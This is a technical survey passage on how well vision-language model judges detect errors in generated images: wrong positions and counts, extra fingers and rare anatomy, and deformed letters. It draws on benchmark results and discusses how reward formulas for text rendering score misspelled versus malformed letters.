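Even with separate checks, strong judges pass some obvious errors. *KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) catalogued such errors while testing whether image generators can apply knowledge of the world, for example by drawing a correct physics diagram. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, received the prompt, the image and a list of statements about what the image should show, and marked each statement as pass, fail or not applicable.

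People labeled the same statements for 480 images from six generators. The judge's marks were correct 94.5% of the time, but that includes many easy items. It caught 80.2% of the statements people had marked as failures, and 92.1% of the failures it reported were real. For statements about relations between objects, accuracy fell to 89.3%. An image had to satisfy every statement to pass, so errors on single statements added up, and the judge's verdict on a whole image was correct 88.1% of the time.

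In one error, the judge was checking the statement that a bride's back is facing a group of women. In the picture, the bride has her back to the viewer and the women stand in the background, facing her. The judge described this arrangement but still passed the statement, because it treated the picture's viewers as an audience inside the scene. Yu and colleagues list confused orientation of human figures as a recurring type of error.

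The bride example also fits the tendency to confirm the prompt. The judge gave the relevant facts in its explanation but then drew the conclusion that matched the statement. In another case, a diagram was supposed to mark two points at about 2.24 and −2.24 on the horizontal axis. The judge reported that the markers were in the right intervals, which Yu and colleagues classified as a mistake in reading the coordinates. A neutral question ("where on the axis are the markers?") might have prevented the mistake, but they didn't test one.

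The judge can also miss duplicates, because it tends to pass a statement once it finds one object that satisfies it, even if the picture contains extra or incorrect ones. Given "there is a wooden bowl on the right," it could pass a picture with three wooden bowls and a metal one. This is partly a fault in the checklist, since the statement doesn't rule out extra bowls. Yu and colleagues suggest adding explicit checks for number, duplicates and consistency, but their published results don't include these checks or a separate error rate for duplicates.

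The recall of 80.2% may also be too high, because Yu and colleagues had used half of the 480 cases to refine the judge's instructions. When they ran the same judge again with the same settings, recall was 74.4%. Recall was 73.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 69.1% for GPT 5.5. These judges missed between a fifth and a third of the failed statements, even though they were told exactly what to check.

The judge's errors had little effect on the generators' ranking. After people corrected them on a sample of 50 images from five generators, only second and third place changed. Mistakes that would matter if each verdict were used as a reward may have little effect on a ranking, because a ranking averages over many images.

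Verdicts on such details can also change when the correct answer stays the same. In *VLTest*, Duan, Lin and Yang (2026) made small changes to photographs and the accompanying text that did not affect the correct answer. They looked for cases where a model answered correctly after either change alone but failed after both. One model answered that the donuts in a photograph were brown, and still did so when either their shading was changed or the question was reworded, but it answered "yellow" when both changes were made.

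Duan and colleagues sorted 180 of these failures by type:

| Type of failure | Number |
|---|---|
| Attribute or entity binding | 52 |
| Spatial or other relations | 46 |
| Number, quantifier or scope | 34 |
| Word meaning or reference | 29 |
| Fine-grained category or part | 19 |

Errors in counts, positions and attributes account for most of the list. The totals depend on what the questions asked, so they don't show that binding is harder than counting. Of the 34 failures on numbers and quantifiers, 26 came from the only one of the three tasks whose statements often depend on a number. The sampled failures also came from small, task-specific models tested on photographs, not from current judges of generated images. The method would still be useful for testing judges, because a generator renders the same wooden bowl in many shades and users describe it in many ways. Testing the image and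 the wording separately can miss failures that occur only with particular combinations of the two.

### Position has improved most

Older scorers could barely judge positions. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* tested whether judges could choose the correct picture from a pair. When the paired prompts differed in only one spatial relation, PickScore, a scorer trained on people's preferences between images, was right 46.1% of the time, no better than chance. VQAScore was right 56.7% of the time, Qwen2.5-VL-72B 71.1%, GPT-5 85.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 93.3%. The task was easier when two or three relations were wrong. GPT-5, for example, rose to 92.4%.

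Picking the better of two images is much easier than checking one. In *GenSpace* (2025), people labeled 900 generated and edited images as spatially correct, partially correct or incorrect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each image separately, and its scores matched their labels only 56.4% of the time. The benchmark also included harder questions, such as how a scene looks from the viewpoint of someone in it and how far apart two objects are.

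*Getting Space Right* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains the best recent comparison of how judges handle wrong counts, positions and attributes. It uses SpaRW-Eval, a set of 5,572 image pairs. To make each pair, a language model changed one constraint in a prompt, an image generator drew both versions, and people confirmed that the second image broke the original prompt in the intended way. The table shows how often a judge preferred the correct image, where guessing would give 50%.

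| Judge | Attributes | Count | Left, right, above, below | Depth | Orientation | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.5 | 85.3 | 48.1 | 58.3 | 67.4 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 95.3 | 93.6 | 67.1 | 68.5 | 76.1 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 97.0 | 99.1 | 79.7 | 76.9 | 94.6 | 76.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90.3 | 92.7 | 63.3 | 56.5 | 76.1 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96.4 | 98.2 | 97.5 | 91.7 | 87.0 | 87.7 |
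| Grok 4.6 | 96.6 | 98.2 | 92.4 | 93.5 | 91.3 | 84.6 |

From Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.8 Flash, accuracy rose by 34 points on position and by about 6 points each on counts and attributes. Position had the most room to improve, but its error rate also fell by the largest proportion, 93%, against 75% for counts and 63% for attributes. In the Qwen family, position also gained the most points from Qwen3-VL-235B to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Counting errors fell by a larger proportion than position errors, from 6.4% to 0.9%, but that is a difference of only a few pairs.

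The position category is also small. Its percentages all fit a total of 79 pairs, which would mean Gemini went from 50 correct to 77. Chance is unlikely to explain a jump that size. But the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached 93.3% on the other set of spatial pairs, so the results don't show steady progress over time. Some of the jump may come from the small, cheap Flash models reaching the level of larger ones. That would still matter in practice, because training a generator requires a very large number of verdicts and developers usually want a cheap judge.

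The way Tan and colleagues built the set offers another hint that phrasing matters. Before people reviewed the images, Qwen3-VL-235B had to confirm that each pair contained the intended violation. The same model later preferred the correct image in only 67.1% of the position pairs. It apparently could often detect a misplaced object when checking for that error, but didn't use that information when given only the prompt and two images. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the filter removed every pair that failed the model's first check.

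Occlusion, where one object should partly hide another, is still among the weakest categories for every judge in the table except Qwen3-VL-8B, which does worst on position. Gemini 3.8 Flash also chose the wrong image in 13% of the orientation pairs, which is consistent with an earlier Gemini model's trouble with the bride.

These figures come from an easier task than judges usually face. Every pair has one correct image and one that breaks a chosen constraint, so the test can't show whether a judge wrongly prefers one of two equally good images. A judge that does well on these pairs can be much less useful on ordinary images. GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model, preferred the correct image in 94.5% of all SpaRW-Eval pairs. When Tan and colleagues had it choose the best of several pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the share of correct answers on a spatial benchmark rose only from 70.8% to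 71.8%. Sometimes there may have been no correct picture to choose. The grader, Qwen3-VL-235B, is itself weak on positions, which may have hidden part of the improvement.

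## Why do malformed hands and extra limbs pass?

Checking a picture against its prompt rarely exposes a six-fingered hand, because people who ask for a picture of a woman waving don't usually specify five fingers. To catch the error, a judge has to know what hands normally look like and notice that this one is different. But that knowledge can also lead the judge to miss the error, because a model that recognizes a hand can report five fingers without counting them.

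### How often generators still get bodies wrong

Generators add parts (a sixth finger, a third arm), leave parts out, fuse neighboring fingers, or bend joints in impossible ways. When people in a picture touch, their limbs can merge. In *When Composition Doesn't Add Up*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave participants four ways to describe a faulty hand, only one of which involves counting: abnormal structure, the wrong number of fingers, abnormal posture and abnormal nails.

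Hu and colleagues recruited 29 people to mark defects in 600 images from Midjourney, Imagen and FLUX. Each person spent about ten hours on the task. The researchers excluded six people based on how long they took, how consistent they were on repeated images and how far they agreed with the others. An image counted as defect-free if most of the remaining 23 people found nothing wrong with it. Only 18 of the roughly 300 images with people or hands were defect-free (about 6%), compared with 136 of the roughly 300 images of objects or scenes (about 45%).

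Defects in the other 94% could range from a distorted face to a computer-generated look, so not all of those images have malformed bodies. The prompts were also deliberately complex, with several people or objects interacting, and simple portraits would probably have fewer defects. Still, when most pictures of people in a difficult set have some visible fault, a judge that misses anatomical errors will pass many bad images.

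### Recalling the number instead of counting

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models count what is in a picture or give the number they expect. They had an image generator draw common animals and then add one leg to each. People kept only the pictures in which the extra leg was clear, which left 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. Vo and colleagues asked five models how many legs each animal had. The models had made no mistakes in an earlier check on unaltered pictures.

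| Model | Correct on altered animals (%) | Gave the usual number (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.00 | 100.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.00 | 100.00 |
| o4-mini | 0.18 | 97.25 |
| o3 | 0.92 | 93.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.52 | 79.67 |
| Average | 2.12 | 94.14 |

By Vo and colleagues' definition, the 94.14% is a share of all answers, though at one point they describe it as a share of the wrong answers. About 96% of the wrong answers were the usual number.

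After seeing the same pictures of altered animals for two seconds, people counted correctly 93.75% of the time. When they saw them for only a fifth of a second, they were right half the time, and about a third of their answers gave the number the animal normally has. People who see the pictures that briefly make the same mistake as the models, but much less often.

### Newer models do better, but unevenly

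Vo and colleagues later tried two newer models on the same animals. Grok 4 was right 2.56% of the time and GPT-5 4.76%.

*CounterCount* (2026) tests 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 554 pairs of normal and altered images. The altered images include a hand with seven fingers and a parrot with four legs. On average, the models were right on 91.6% of the normal images and 49.5% of the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on altered images, the models gave the usual number. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most accurate model on normal images, at 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones.

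The average near 50% on *CounterCount* isn't comparable with the 2% on Vo and colleagues' test, which always added a single leg. Some of the changes in *CounterCount* are hard to overlook, such as a giraffe with five heads. The multiple-choice format doesn't explain the difference, since the models still averaged 46.8% when they had to supply the number themselves.

*CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the judges from FOCUS on pairs of normal and altered pictures. The table gives the judges' accuracy on the 100 pairs in which the altered picture shows an unusual number of parts, such as a six-fingered hand or an animal with extra legs.

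| Model | Question format | Normal images (%) | Altered images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Yes or no | 97 | 61 |
| GPT-5.4 | Multiple choice | 90 | 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes or no | 87 | 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Multiple choice | 80 | 79 |

Body parts were GPT-5.4's weakest subject in the benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better on altered images but made more mistakes on normal ones. In the yes-or-no format, the right answer for an altered image is always "no," so a model that readily answers "no" will catch more anomalies and raise more false alarms. Some multiple-choice questions also hint at an anomaly. One asks what is unusual about the hands, even when they are normal. Gemini's lead is too large to dismiss, but a developer using it as a judge should check how often it rejects normal hands.

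### The evidence can be there and go unused

The wording of the question doesn't seem to trigger the usual answer. When *CounterCount* replaced "parrot" with "animal" in its questions, accuracy barely changed. Making the subject harder to recognize did help. Blurring everything except the counted parts raised accuracy on altered images by 4.3 points. When Vo and colleagues removed the background from their pictures, average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14% across all their subjects, which also include logos, flags and game boards.

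Vo and colleagues investigated where a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision, loses information about an animal's extra leg. A simple classifier trained on the output of the model's vision encoder told four-legged mammals from five-legged ones with 95.26% accuracy. The full model, using the same encoder, was right 49.71% of the time, which is no better than guessing, and it answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. A classifier trained on the last layer of the language model reached 89.08%, so most of the information was still present shortly before the model wrote its answer.

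This fits the earlier finding by Veikherman and colleagues that visual tokens often contain evidence the model doesn't use in its answer. But an editing tool had added the fifth legs, so the classifier may have learned to detect traces of editing as well as legs. The language model in this experiment also has only half a billion parameters.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a more detailed account of the same kind of error in another small model, Gemma 3 4B, by tracing which internal features influenced its answer about a six-fingered hand. The vision encoder's output strongly emphasized "hand" in general, and the hand features activated those for "five." Features for "six" were about as weak as those for unrelated numbers. The model does have features that respond to visible quantities, but the stronger signal outweighed them. On this account, both the encoder and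 the language model contribute to the error, so a better language model alone might not fix it.

### Real hands with six fingers

All these tests use generated or edited pictures, so something odd about the images might explain the models' errors. Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* by collecting 100 real medical images of rare anatomy and 100 of typical anatomy, including photographs, X-rays and CT scans. They asked 25 models simple questions about what was visible. The models averaged 71% accuracy on typical anatomy and 28% on rare anatomy, while three medical students scored 91.2% and 83.0%.

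For patients with more than five fingers on a hand, the models answered "five" in 74% of cases. That figure covers many models but few hands, because the benchmark has only 14 atypical images for its question about fingers or toes. But the models made the same kind of mistake with kidneys, reporting two separate ones in 96% of cases where a patient's kidneys had fused into one. The failure therefore also occurs with images of real patients, so making generated images more realistic won't fix it.

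### Size, reasoning and warnings

Larger models don't reliably do better. Mayer and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL's accuracy on rare anatomy was 25.0% with 2 billion parameters and 25.9% with 235 billion. Vo and colleagues found that the largest Qwen2.5-VL gave the usual answer more often than a much smaller version (67.94% against 52.56%), perhaps because it had memorized more facts. By contrast, Chen and colleagues found that accuracy on their altered images rose from 36.17% to 50.83% between the 2-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of the standard Qwen3-VL. In *CounterCount*, larger open models also generally did better than smaller ones from the same family. Size seems to help with everyday subjects, but the larger models still get about half of the altered images wrong.

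More reasoning has a small and inconsistent effect. Mayer and colleagues ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and each model's accuracy on rare anatomy varied by no more than about four points, in no consistent direction. In *CounterCount*, turning reasoning on improved four models' scores by an average of 3.8 points. Chen and colleagues saw larger gains, of about 8 to 17 points, when they compared the reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL with the standard ones, but those versions also differ in training.

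In one transcript, reasoning failed on a picture of a person with five fingers on one hand and six on the other. The smallest reasoning model wrote "Let's count," reported five fingers on each hand, and concluded that both were normal. It never listed the fingers one by one, and the extra text added no information from the image.

Telling models that the anatomy might be unusual helps somewhat. When Mayer and colleagues added a warning about rare cases to the prompt, accuracy on rare anatomy rose by 4 to 14 points for seven of eight models but fell by 6 points for the eighth, GLM-4.5V. A similar warning in *CounterCount* raised accuracy on altered images by 4.3 points, to 53.8%.

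A much stronger instruction changed the answers greatly. Mayer and colleagues told three models that an image probably showed atypical anatomy, gave them the answer this implied, and instructed them to answer differently only if they saw direct evidence against it. The suggested answer was correct for the atypical images and wrong for the typical ones.

| Model | Atypical images, normal prompt (%) | Atypical, reversed expectation (%) | Typical images, normal prompt (%) | Typical, reversed expectation (%) |
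|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44 | 95 | 80 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 82 | 81 | 43 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 50 | 67 | 57 |

The prompt had given GPT-5 the answer, so the 95% doesn't mean that it had learned to see rare anatomy. The fall on typical images is more telling. GPT-5 could have rejected the suggestion by looking at an ordinary hand or kidney, but it did so only 42% of the time. That is still far from zero, so the image had some influence, but the text could replace an expectation of typical anatomy with an expectation of rare anatomy.

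Judges normally see the generator's prompt, so a user who writes "perfect hands, five fingers" to get a better picture may also make the judge more likely to pass malformed hands. None of these studies tested this directly, but it would match judges' tendency to confirm counts and positions that appear in the question.

### Could something else explain the misses?

Expectation isn't the only plausible cause. Models may have seen few labeled examples of malformed bodies in training. Hands are often small in a picture, and fingers hide behind each other. Each explanation makes a different prediction:

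| Possible main cause | What should follow |
|---|---|
| Prior expectation | Wrong answers cluster on the usual number, and the model counts unfamiliar shapes better |
| Few labeled malformations | Training on labeled examples helps, even with parts the examples didn't cover |
| Small parts | The same hand is easier to judge when it is larger |
| Hidden parts | The errors disappear when every part is in plain view |

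The errors cluster on the usual number, and leading models can count small numbers of ordinary things. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), two Gemini models got nearly everything right on photographs with few objects. But expectation can't explain all of the errors. Vo and colleagues showed o4-mini labeled examples of a normal and an altered animal, then told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of answers giving the usual number fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but accuracy rose only from 0.18% to 8.30%, because most of the answers were now other wrong numbers. With the same help, GPT-4.1 reached 60.81% accuracy, so models differ greatly in how well they can count once they stop giving the usual answer.

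The *CDH-Bench* results also suggest that ordinary miscounting matters. When GPT-5.4 got a multiple-choice question about an unusual count wrong, it chose the usual number 54% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give the usual number 33% of the time. Expectation clearly biases the answers, but nearly half of the errors were other wrong numbers.

Some evidence suggests that better training data would help. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), researchers trained two small Qwen2.5-VL models to count legs on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals. Accuracy on Vo and colleagues' altered animals rose from 0% to 22–35%, depending on the model and training method. Improvements on the other subjects were smaller and less consistent. If this holds for hands, developers can't expect training on leg counting to teach a model to spot malformed fingers, and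 would need examples of each kind of fault.

Training a model to locate each part before counting seems to help more. When Molmo-72B marked the altered animals' legs with points, it counted them correctly 90.11% of the time, so the pictures evidently contained enough detail to count from. Asking a general model to mark parts doesn't have the same effect. When Mayer and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro draw a box around every relevant body part, the number of boxes was right for only 9.9% of the atypical images and matched typical anatomy for 73.6%. The model apparently drew boxes for the usual number of parts rather than the number in the image.

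Image size made little difference in these tests. When Vo and colleagues enlarged their pictures from 384 to 1,152 pixels on the longer side, average accuracy across all subjects rose only from 15.43% to 18.28%. But enlarging the whole picture doesn't change how much of it a part occupies. The models did much worse on altered car badges (0.44%) than on altered shoe logos (17.57%), which Vo and colleagues attribute partly to the badges being smaller. A hand in the background of a group portrait may get only a few visual tokens, and these may not capture a defect at all. Showing a judge the same six-fingered hand at several sizes, with a normal hand at each size for comparison, would help separate the two causes.

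Hidden parts can't explain the main results either, because people checked that the altered parts were clearly visible. But in ordinary pictures, hidden parts do make it hard to judge whether a finger is missing. *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2025) treats six or more fingers as a reliable sign of a generator's error, but not four, because the fifth may be behind the others. Even when nothing is hidden, models overlook missing parts more often than added ones. In *CounterCount*, they gave the usual number for 64 to 67% of images with a part removed and 22 to 36% of those with parts added. A four-fingered hand is therefore likely to pass, both because the judge tends to assume five fingers and because the fifth could plausibly be hidden.

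Expectation is the best-supported explanation for wrong counts of clearly visible parts, and poor counting is the second best. In the crowded scenes that people actually request, small and hidden parts probably matter more.

### Five fingers, but the wrong shape

Many malformed hands have the right number of fingers, but two may be fused up to the first joint, or one may bend backward. Even a judge that counts perfectly could miss these faults. The accuracy figures for counting legs or fingers don't show how often a judge counts correctly but misses the fault.

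Expectations can affect how models judge shape as well as number. The medical benchmark includes macrodactyly, a condition in which a finger grows abnormally large. Mayer and colleagues asked models which finger was the longest. In the example they show, models named the middle finger, which is the longest on a typical hand, although another finger was visibly longer.

That question at least told the models what to compare. A judge of generated images usually has to discover for itself that something is wrong. Mayer and colleagues tried this by asking ten models whether they could see anything atypical in each image and why. Most of the models said yes to most of the images, typical and atypical alike. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 99 of the 100 atypical images but named the relevant abnormality in only 34.1% of those it flagged, and no other model did better. (Some of the typical images may have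 contained unrelated abnormalities, so not every extra flag was necessarily a false alarm.)

Gemini's recall, measured by flags alone, therefore greatly overstates how many faults the model detected. Testing whether a judge can detect misshapen hands requires pairs of hands with the same number of fingers, where one hand is deformed. It also requires normal hands in awkward positions, such as clenched fists and interlaced fingers. The judge should have to name the fault or point to it.

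It may be easier to train a model to locate a fault than to explain it. Hu and colleagues used their participants' clicks to train a small network to mark the defective areas of an image, such as extra or twisted fingers. Its marks looked closer to people's than those of OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, which had no such training, but they show only four examples.

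## Why do judges read garbled text as correct?

Letters can go wrong in the same two ways as hands. An image may contain the wrong letters, or the right letters badly drawn. If a user asks for a café sign that reads "COFFEE," the generator may misspell it as "COFFFE" in flawless lettering. Or it may spell the word correctly but deform a letter, for example by breaking the stem of an F.

The text errors in FOCUS, such as "Braethe" on the foggy window, were misspellings. Deformed letters are harder to catch because the usual check transcribes the text in an image and compares the transcript with the prompt. A transcript records which letters a model recognized but not how they looked.

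Whether a judge notices a badly drawn character also depends on the script. *TextVerifier* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a badly drawn English letter often changes the word, which a transcript will show. A Chinese character with an extra stroke usually still passes for the intended one, so the text reads correctly and the judge misses the fault.

### Repaired letters and skipped lines

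*TextPecker* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways models misread flawed text. It reports that both occur in vision-language models and in text-recognition (OCR) systems, which are specialized programs that transcribe the text in an image.

The first is repair. The model finds a broken F in the middle of "COFFEE," and because the familiar word fits the other letters, it writes "COFFEE." The second is omission. When text is so blurred or distorted that the model has little confidence in any reading, it leaves the text out, as if that part of the image were blank. A poster with a crisp title above two lines of scribble then yields a transcript with only the title. (Models also miss some text that people read easily, such as words formed by an image's coarse structure, the subject of *When MLLMs miss what humans read* (2026).)

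Repairing text is useful in ordinary reading. If a branch hides part of a street sign, a driver wants the whole name, and training examples for text recognition give the whole name as the right answer. Chen and colleagues argue that recognition and checking therefore have opposite goals. A good recognizer gives the same answer whatever the font, blur or wear, so training for recognition works against checking, which requires responding to small differences in shape.

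Models do the same thing with damaged documents, where researchers call it OCR hallucination. For *Seeing is Believing?* (2025), He, Zhang and colleagues blurred or covered parts of identity cards, receipts and prescriptions, then asked models to read them. If the word "Beautiful" has a smudged but legible "e" and an illegible "t" and "i", the correct answer keeps the "e" and leaves two blanks. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-4o scored 30.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35.0. He, Zhang and colleagues attribute the hallucinations to the models' reliance on language patterns and to training data that rarely includes damaged text.

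The scores reflect more than guessing, though. GPT-4o scored only 22.8 on fully legible characters, lower than its 36.1 on damaged ones, so it may also have had trouble with the answer format or the questions. Training can change the habit of guessing. He and colleagues trained a small Qwen2.5-VL model with rewards for reading what was legible and leaving the rest blank. It scored 58.1, and its performance on ordinary text-reading tasks barely changed.

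### Can models point out a deformed letter?

Zhu and colleagues asked models to transcribe images of generated text and put a special marker in place of any character with a structural flaw, such as a missing stroke. Human annotators had marked the flaws in about four-fifths of the test items, and the rest contained computer-made text. The table gives F1 scores for whole images.

| Model | English | Chinese |
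|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6, with reasoning | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Three text-recognition systems | 0 | 0.03 or less |
| TextPecker, built on Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| TextPecker, built on InternVL3-8B | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Zhu and colleagues trained TextPecker, a vision-language model, on 1.4 million samples. Nearly half came from generated images in which people had marked the deformed characters. The rest were synthetic, and in many of them a program had deleted, swapped or inserted strokes. The synthetic samples mattered most for Chinese, which has thousands of characters and far more possible deformations than people could label. Without them, the Qwen-based version scored only 0.76 in Chinese and was also worse at reading well-formed characters.

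Poor reading doesn't explain the untrained models' low scores. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly transcribed about 81% of the legible English text in the same images but flagged almost none of the deformed letters.

The scoring accepts a model's count of deformed characters if it falls between 0.7 × *N* and *N* / 0.7, where *N* is the number people marked in the image. If people marked ten, any count from 7 to 14 passes, but if they marked one or two, the model has to give the exact number. This rule can overstate a model's accuracy, because it checks how many characters the model flagged and not which ones. It can also understate it, since a model that finds six of ten deformed characters gets no credit for that image.

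Other details of the test favor TextPecker. The instruction was to mark characters that were both flawed and "unrecognizable." A general model that could still read a broken F had some reason to leave it unmarked, while TextPecker had learned the annotators' standard from examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro transcribed only 41.5% of the legible English text, so it seems to have done poorly on the task as a whole. The zeros for text-recognition systems were almost inevitable, because those systems cannot report that a letter is deformed. Even so, the wording of one instruction is unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between 0.2 and 0.87.

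### Newer judges still miss most of them

Two tests from October 2026 include more recent models. In the first, *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a new set of images and counted individual flaw markers, so a model that found some of the flaws in an image got partial credit. They also trained their own reader, TextDART, which marks the location of each piece of text as well as its deformed characters.

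| Model | English precision (%) | English recall (%) | English F1 | Chinese F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.0 | 16.8 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.1 | 35.9 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| TextPecker | 75.1 | 48.6 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| TextDART | 78.0 | 78.7 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro does much better here than Gemini 2.5 Pro did on the earlier test, but the images and scoring differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Pro still missed almost two-thirds of the English flaws, although it transcribed 89% of the legible text. TextPecker's English score is much lower here than on its makers' own test. TextDART's makers built this test, so TextDART has the same advantage here that TextPecker had on the earlier one.

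Chen and colleagues made the task about as simple as possible. They cropped 7,358 Chinese characters from 308 generated images, and annotators found rendering errors in 642 of the characters. The researchers showed each judge one character at a time, told it which character was intended, and asked it to check for missing, extra, broken or misplaced strokes while ignoring font, color and texture.

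| Checker | Faulty characters caught, of 642 | Recall (%) | False alarms, of 6,716 | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37 | 5.8 | 57 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 78 | 12.1 | 66 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 347 | 54.0 | 1,122 | 23.6 |
| PP-OCRv6, confidence below 0.90 | 223 | 34.7 | 140 | 61.4 |
| TextPecker (Qwen version) | 491 | 76.5 | 531 | 48.0 |
| TextVerifier | 551 | 85.8 | 113 | 83.0 |

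GPT-5.6 Sol passed 94% of the faulty characters even though it was shown nothing else and told what kind of fault to look for. Gemini 3.7 Flash caught over half, but more than three-quarters of the characters it flagged were fine. PP-OCRv6, an ordinary text-recognition system, had a higher F1 score than all three general models when Chen and colleagues flagged every character it read with less than 90% confidence. Its confidence is far from reliable, though. In one example it was over 99% for a character that was clearly wrong.

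Naming the intended character may have made judges more likely to accept a garbled one. Judges tend to confirm counts and positions that appear in the question, and asking "is this a correct rendering of this character?" invites the same mistake. Chen and colleagues named the character to give the general models the same information as TextVerifier, and they didn't test a version without the name. TextPecker, which didn't receive the character's name in its own test format, caught far more of the errors but also raised 531 false alarms.

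TextVerifier avoids transcription. It stores ten typical shapes for each character, taken from real images, and flags a new character if it differs too much from all ten. This makes it a narrow tool that needs another program to find each character and specify which one it should be.

A judge can also answer correctly but miss malformed characters if it is asked only whether the text is readable. *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 to estimate how many characters in an image are clearly readable, and reports high rates for most generators. But a character with an extra stroke can still be clearly readable, so these rates don't show that the characters are well formed.

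### When an odd letter is only a typeface

A checker that treats every unusual letter shape as an error would reject calligraphy, neon signs and most film posters. Fonts cause errors even when models only have to read the text. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.2, exam questions as pictures of text in four styles: a standard typeface, the same typeface with inverted colors, a typewriter-like font and a handwriting font. The choice of font changed accuracy by up to 47 percentage points, and the handwriting font lowered it most.

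Sun and colleagues measured whether the models answered the questions correctly, so misread letters may not account for all of that loss. When a question arrives as an image, models write much shorter answers and skip steps, which Sun and colleagues consider the main reason models do worse on images of text. A model's transcription accuracy was only weakly correlated (0.24) with how well it answered. Still, the handwriting result suggests that a judge could mark a correctly spelled sign as wrong because it is in a script font. Using such a judge as a reward would favor plain lettering.

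TextPecker has this weakness too. Zhu and colleagues tested it on text from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which supplied none of its training images. Its F1 for deformed characters was 0.75 on normal lettering and 0.57 on extremely stylized lettering, and the share of legible text it transcribed correctly fell from 83% to 58%. Designers deliberately join strokes, add ornaments and turn letters into pictures, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such text has no single correct form to check against.

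### What the usual reward pays for

Developers commonly train generators to write by rewarding an accurate transcript. *TextRefine* (2026) lists Seedream 2.0 and 3.0, X-Omni and BLIP3o-NEXT among the generators trained this way. The usual reward is

S = 1 − Ne / Nt

where *Nt* is the number of characters in the requested text and *Ne* is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn the transcript into the requested text. "COFFFE" needs one substitution to become "COFFEE," so it earns 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. "COFFEE" with a broken F earns the full 1 if the reader repairs the letter.

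Omission has a more limited effect. If the reader skips a line that the user requested, the missing characters correctly lower the reward. But if the generator adds illegible scribble that nobody requested and the reader skips it, the image still receives the full reward.

Zhu and colleagues replaced this reward with the average of two scores. The semantic score compares the words in TextPecker's transcript with the requested words. It pairs them up so that the total edit distance is as small as possible, which means that two signs in the wrong order don't count as errors, and it penalizes missing and extra words. For a single word it works like the usual reward, except that a flaw marker counts as a wrong letter. The structural score depends only on the flaws:

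structural score = 1 − 5 × (flagged characters / all characters), with a minimum of 0

The factor of 5 is there because strong generators deform few letters, and without it one deformed character in a long text would hardly affect the reward.

Suppose one letter of "COFFEE" is deformed and TextPecker flags it. The semantic score is 5/6, because one of the six characters no longer matches. The structural score is 1 − 5 × 1/6 = 1/6. Their average is 0.5, half the sign's score under the usual reward. The table compares this with other versions of the sign, assuming that the ordinary reader reads every deformed letter as the intended one and TextPecker flags every one.

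| Sign | Usual reward | Semantic score | Structural score | TextPecker reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "COFFEE," well drawn | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "COFFFE," well drawn | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.92 |
| "COFFEE," one deformed letter | 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| "COFFEE," two deformed letters | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |

The two rewards rank the misspelled sign and the deformed one in opposite orders. Under the usual reward, a generator scores higher for an ambiguous smudge that the reader will take for an E than for a clean but wrong letter. TextPecker's reward penalizes a deformed letter six times as heavily as a wrong one in a word of this length. The designers chose this weighting, and a developer who cares more about spelling than appearance could give the semantic score a larger share.

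*TextAlign* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different replacement, in which a general vision-language model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks for eight defects, including dropped words, substituted letters and severely misshapen characters. The reward is the share of checks that find nothing wrong, so a misshapen letter that triggers only its own check removes at most one-eighth of the full reward. After training with this reward, the generators spelled more accurately according to a separate text-recognition system, and people preferred their images to those made before the training. But the recognition system doesn't measure whether the letters became better formed, and the tests above suggest that a general model will often miss misshapen letters.

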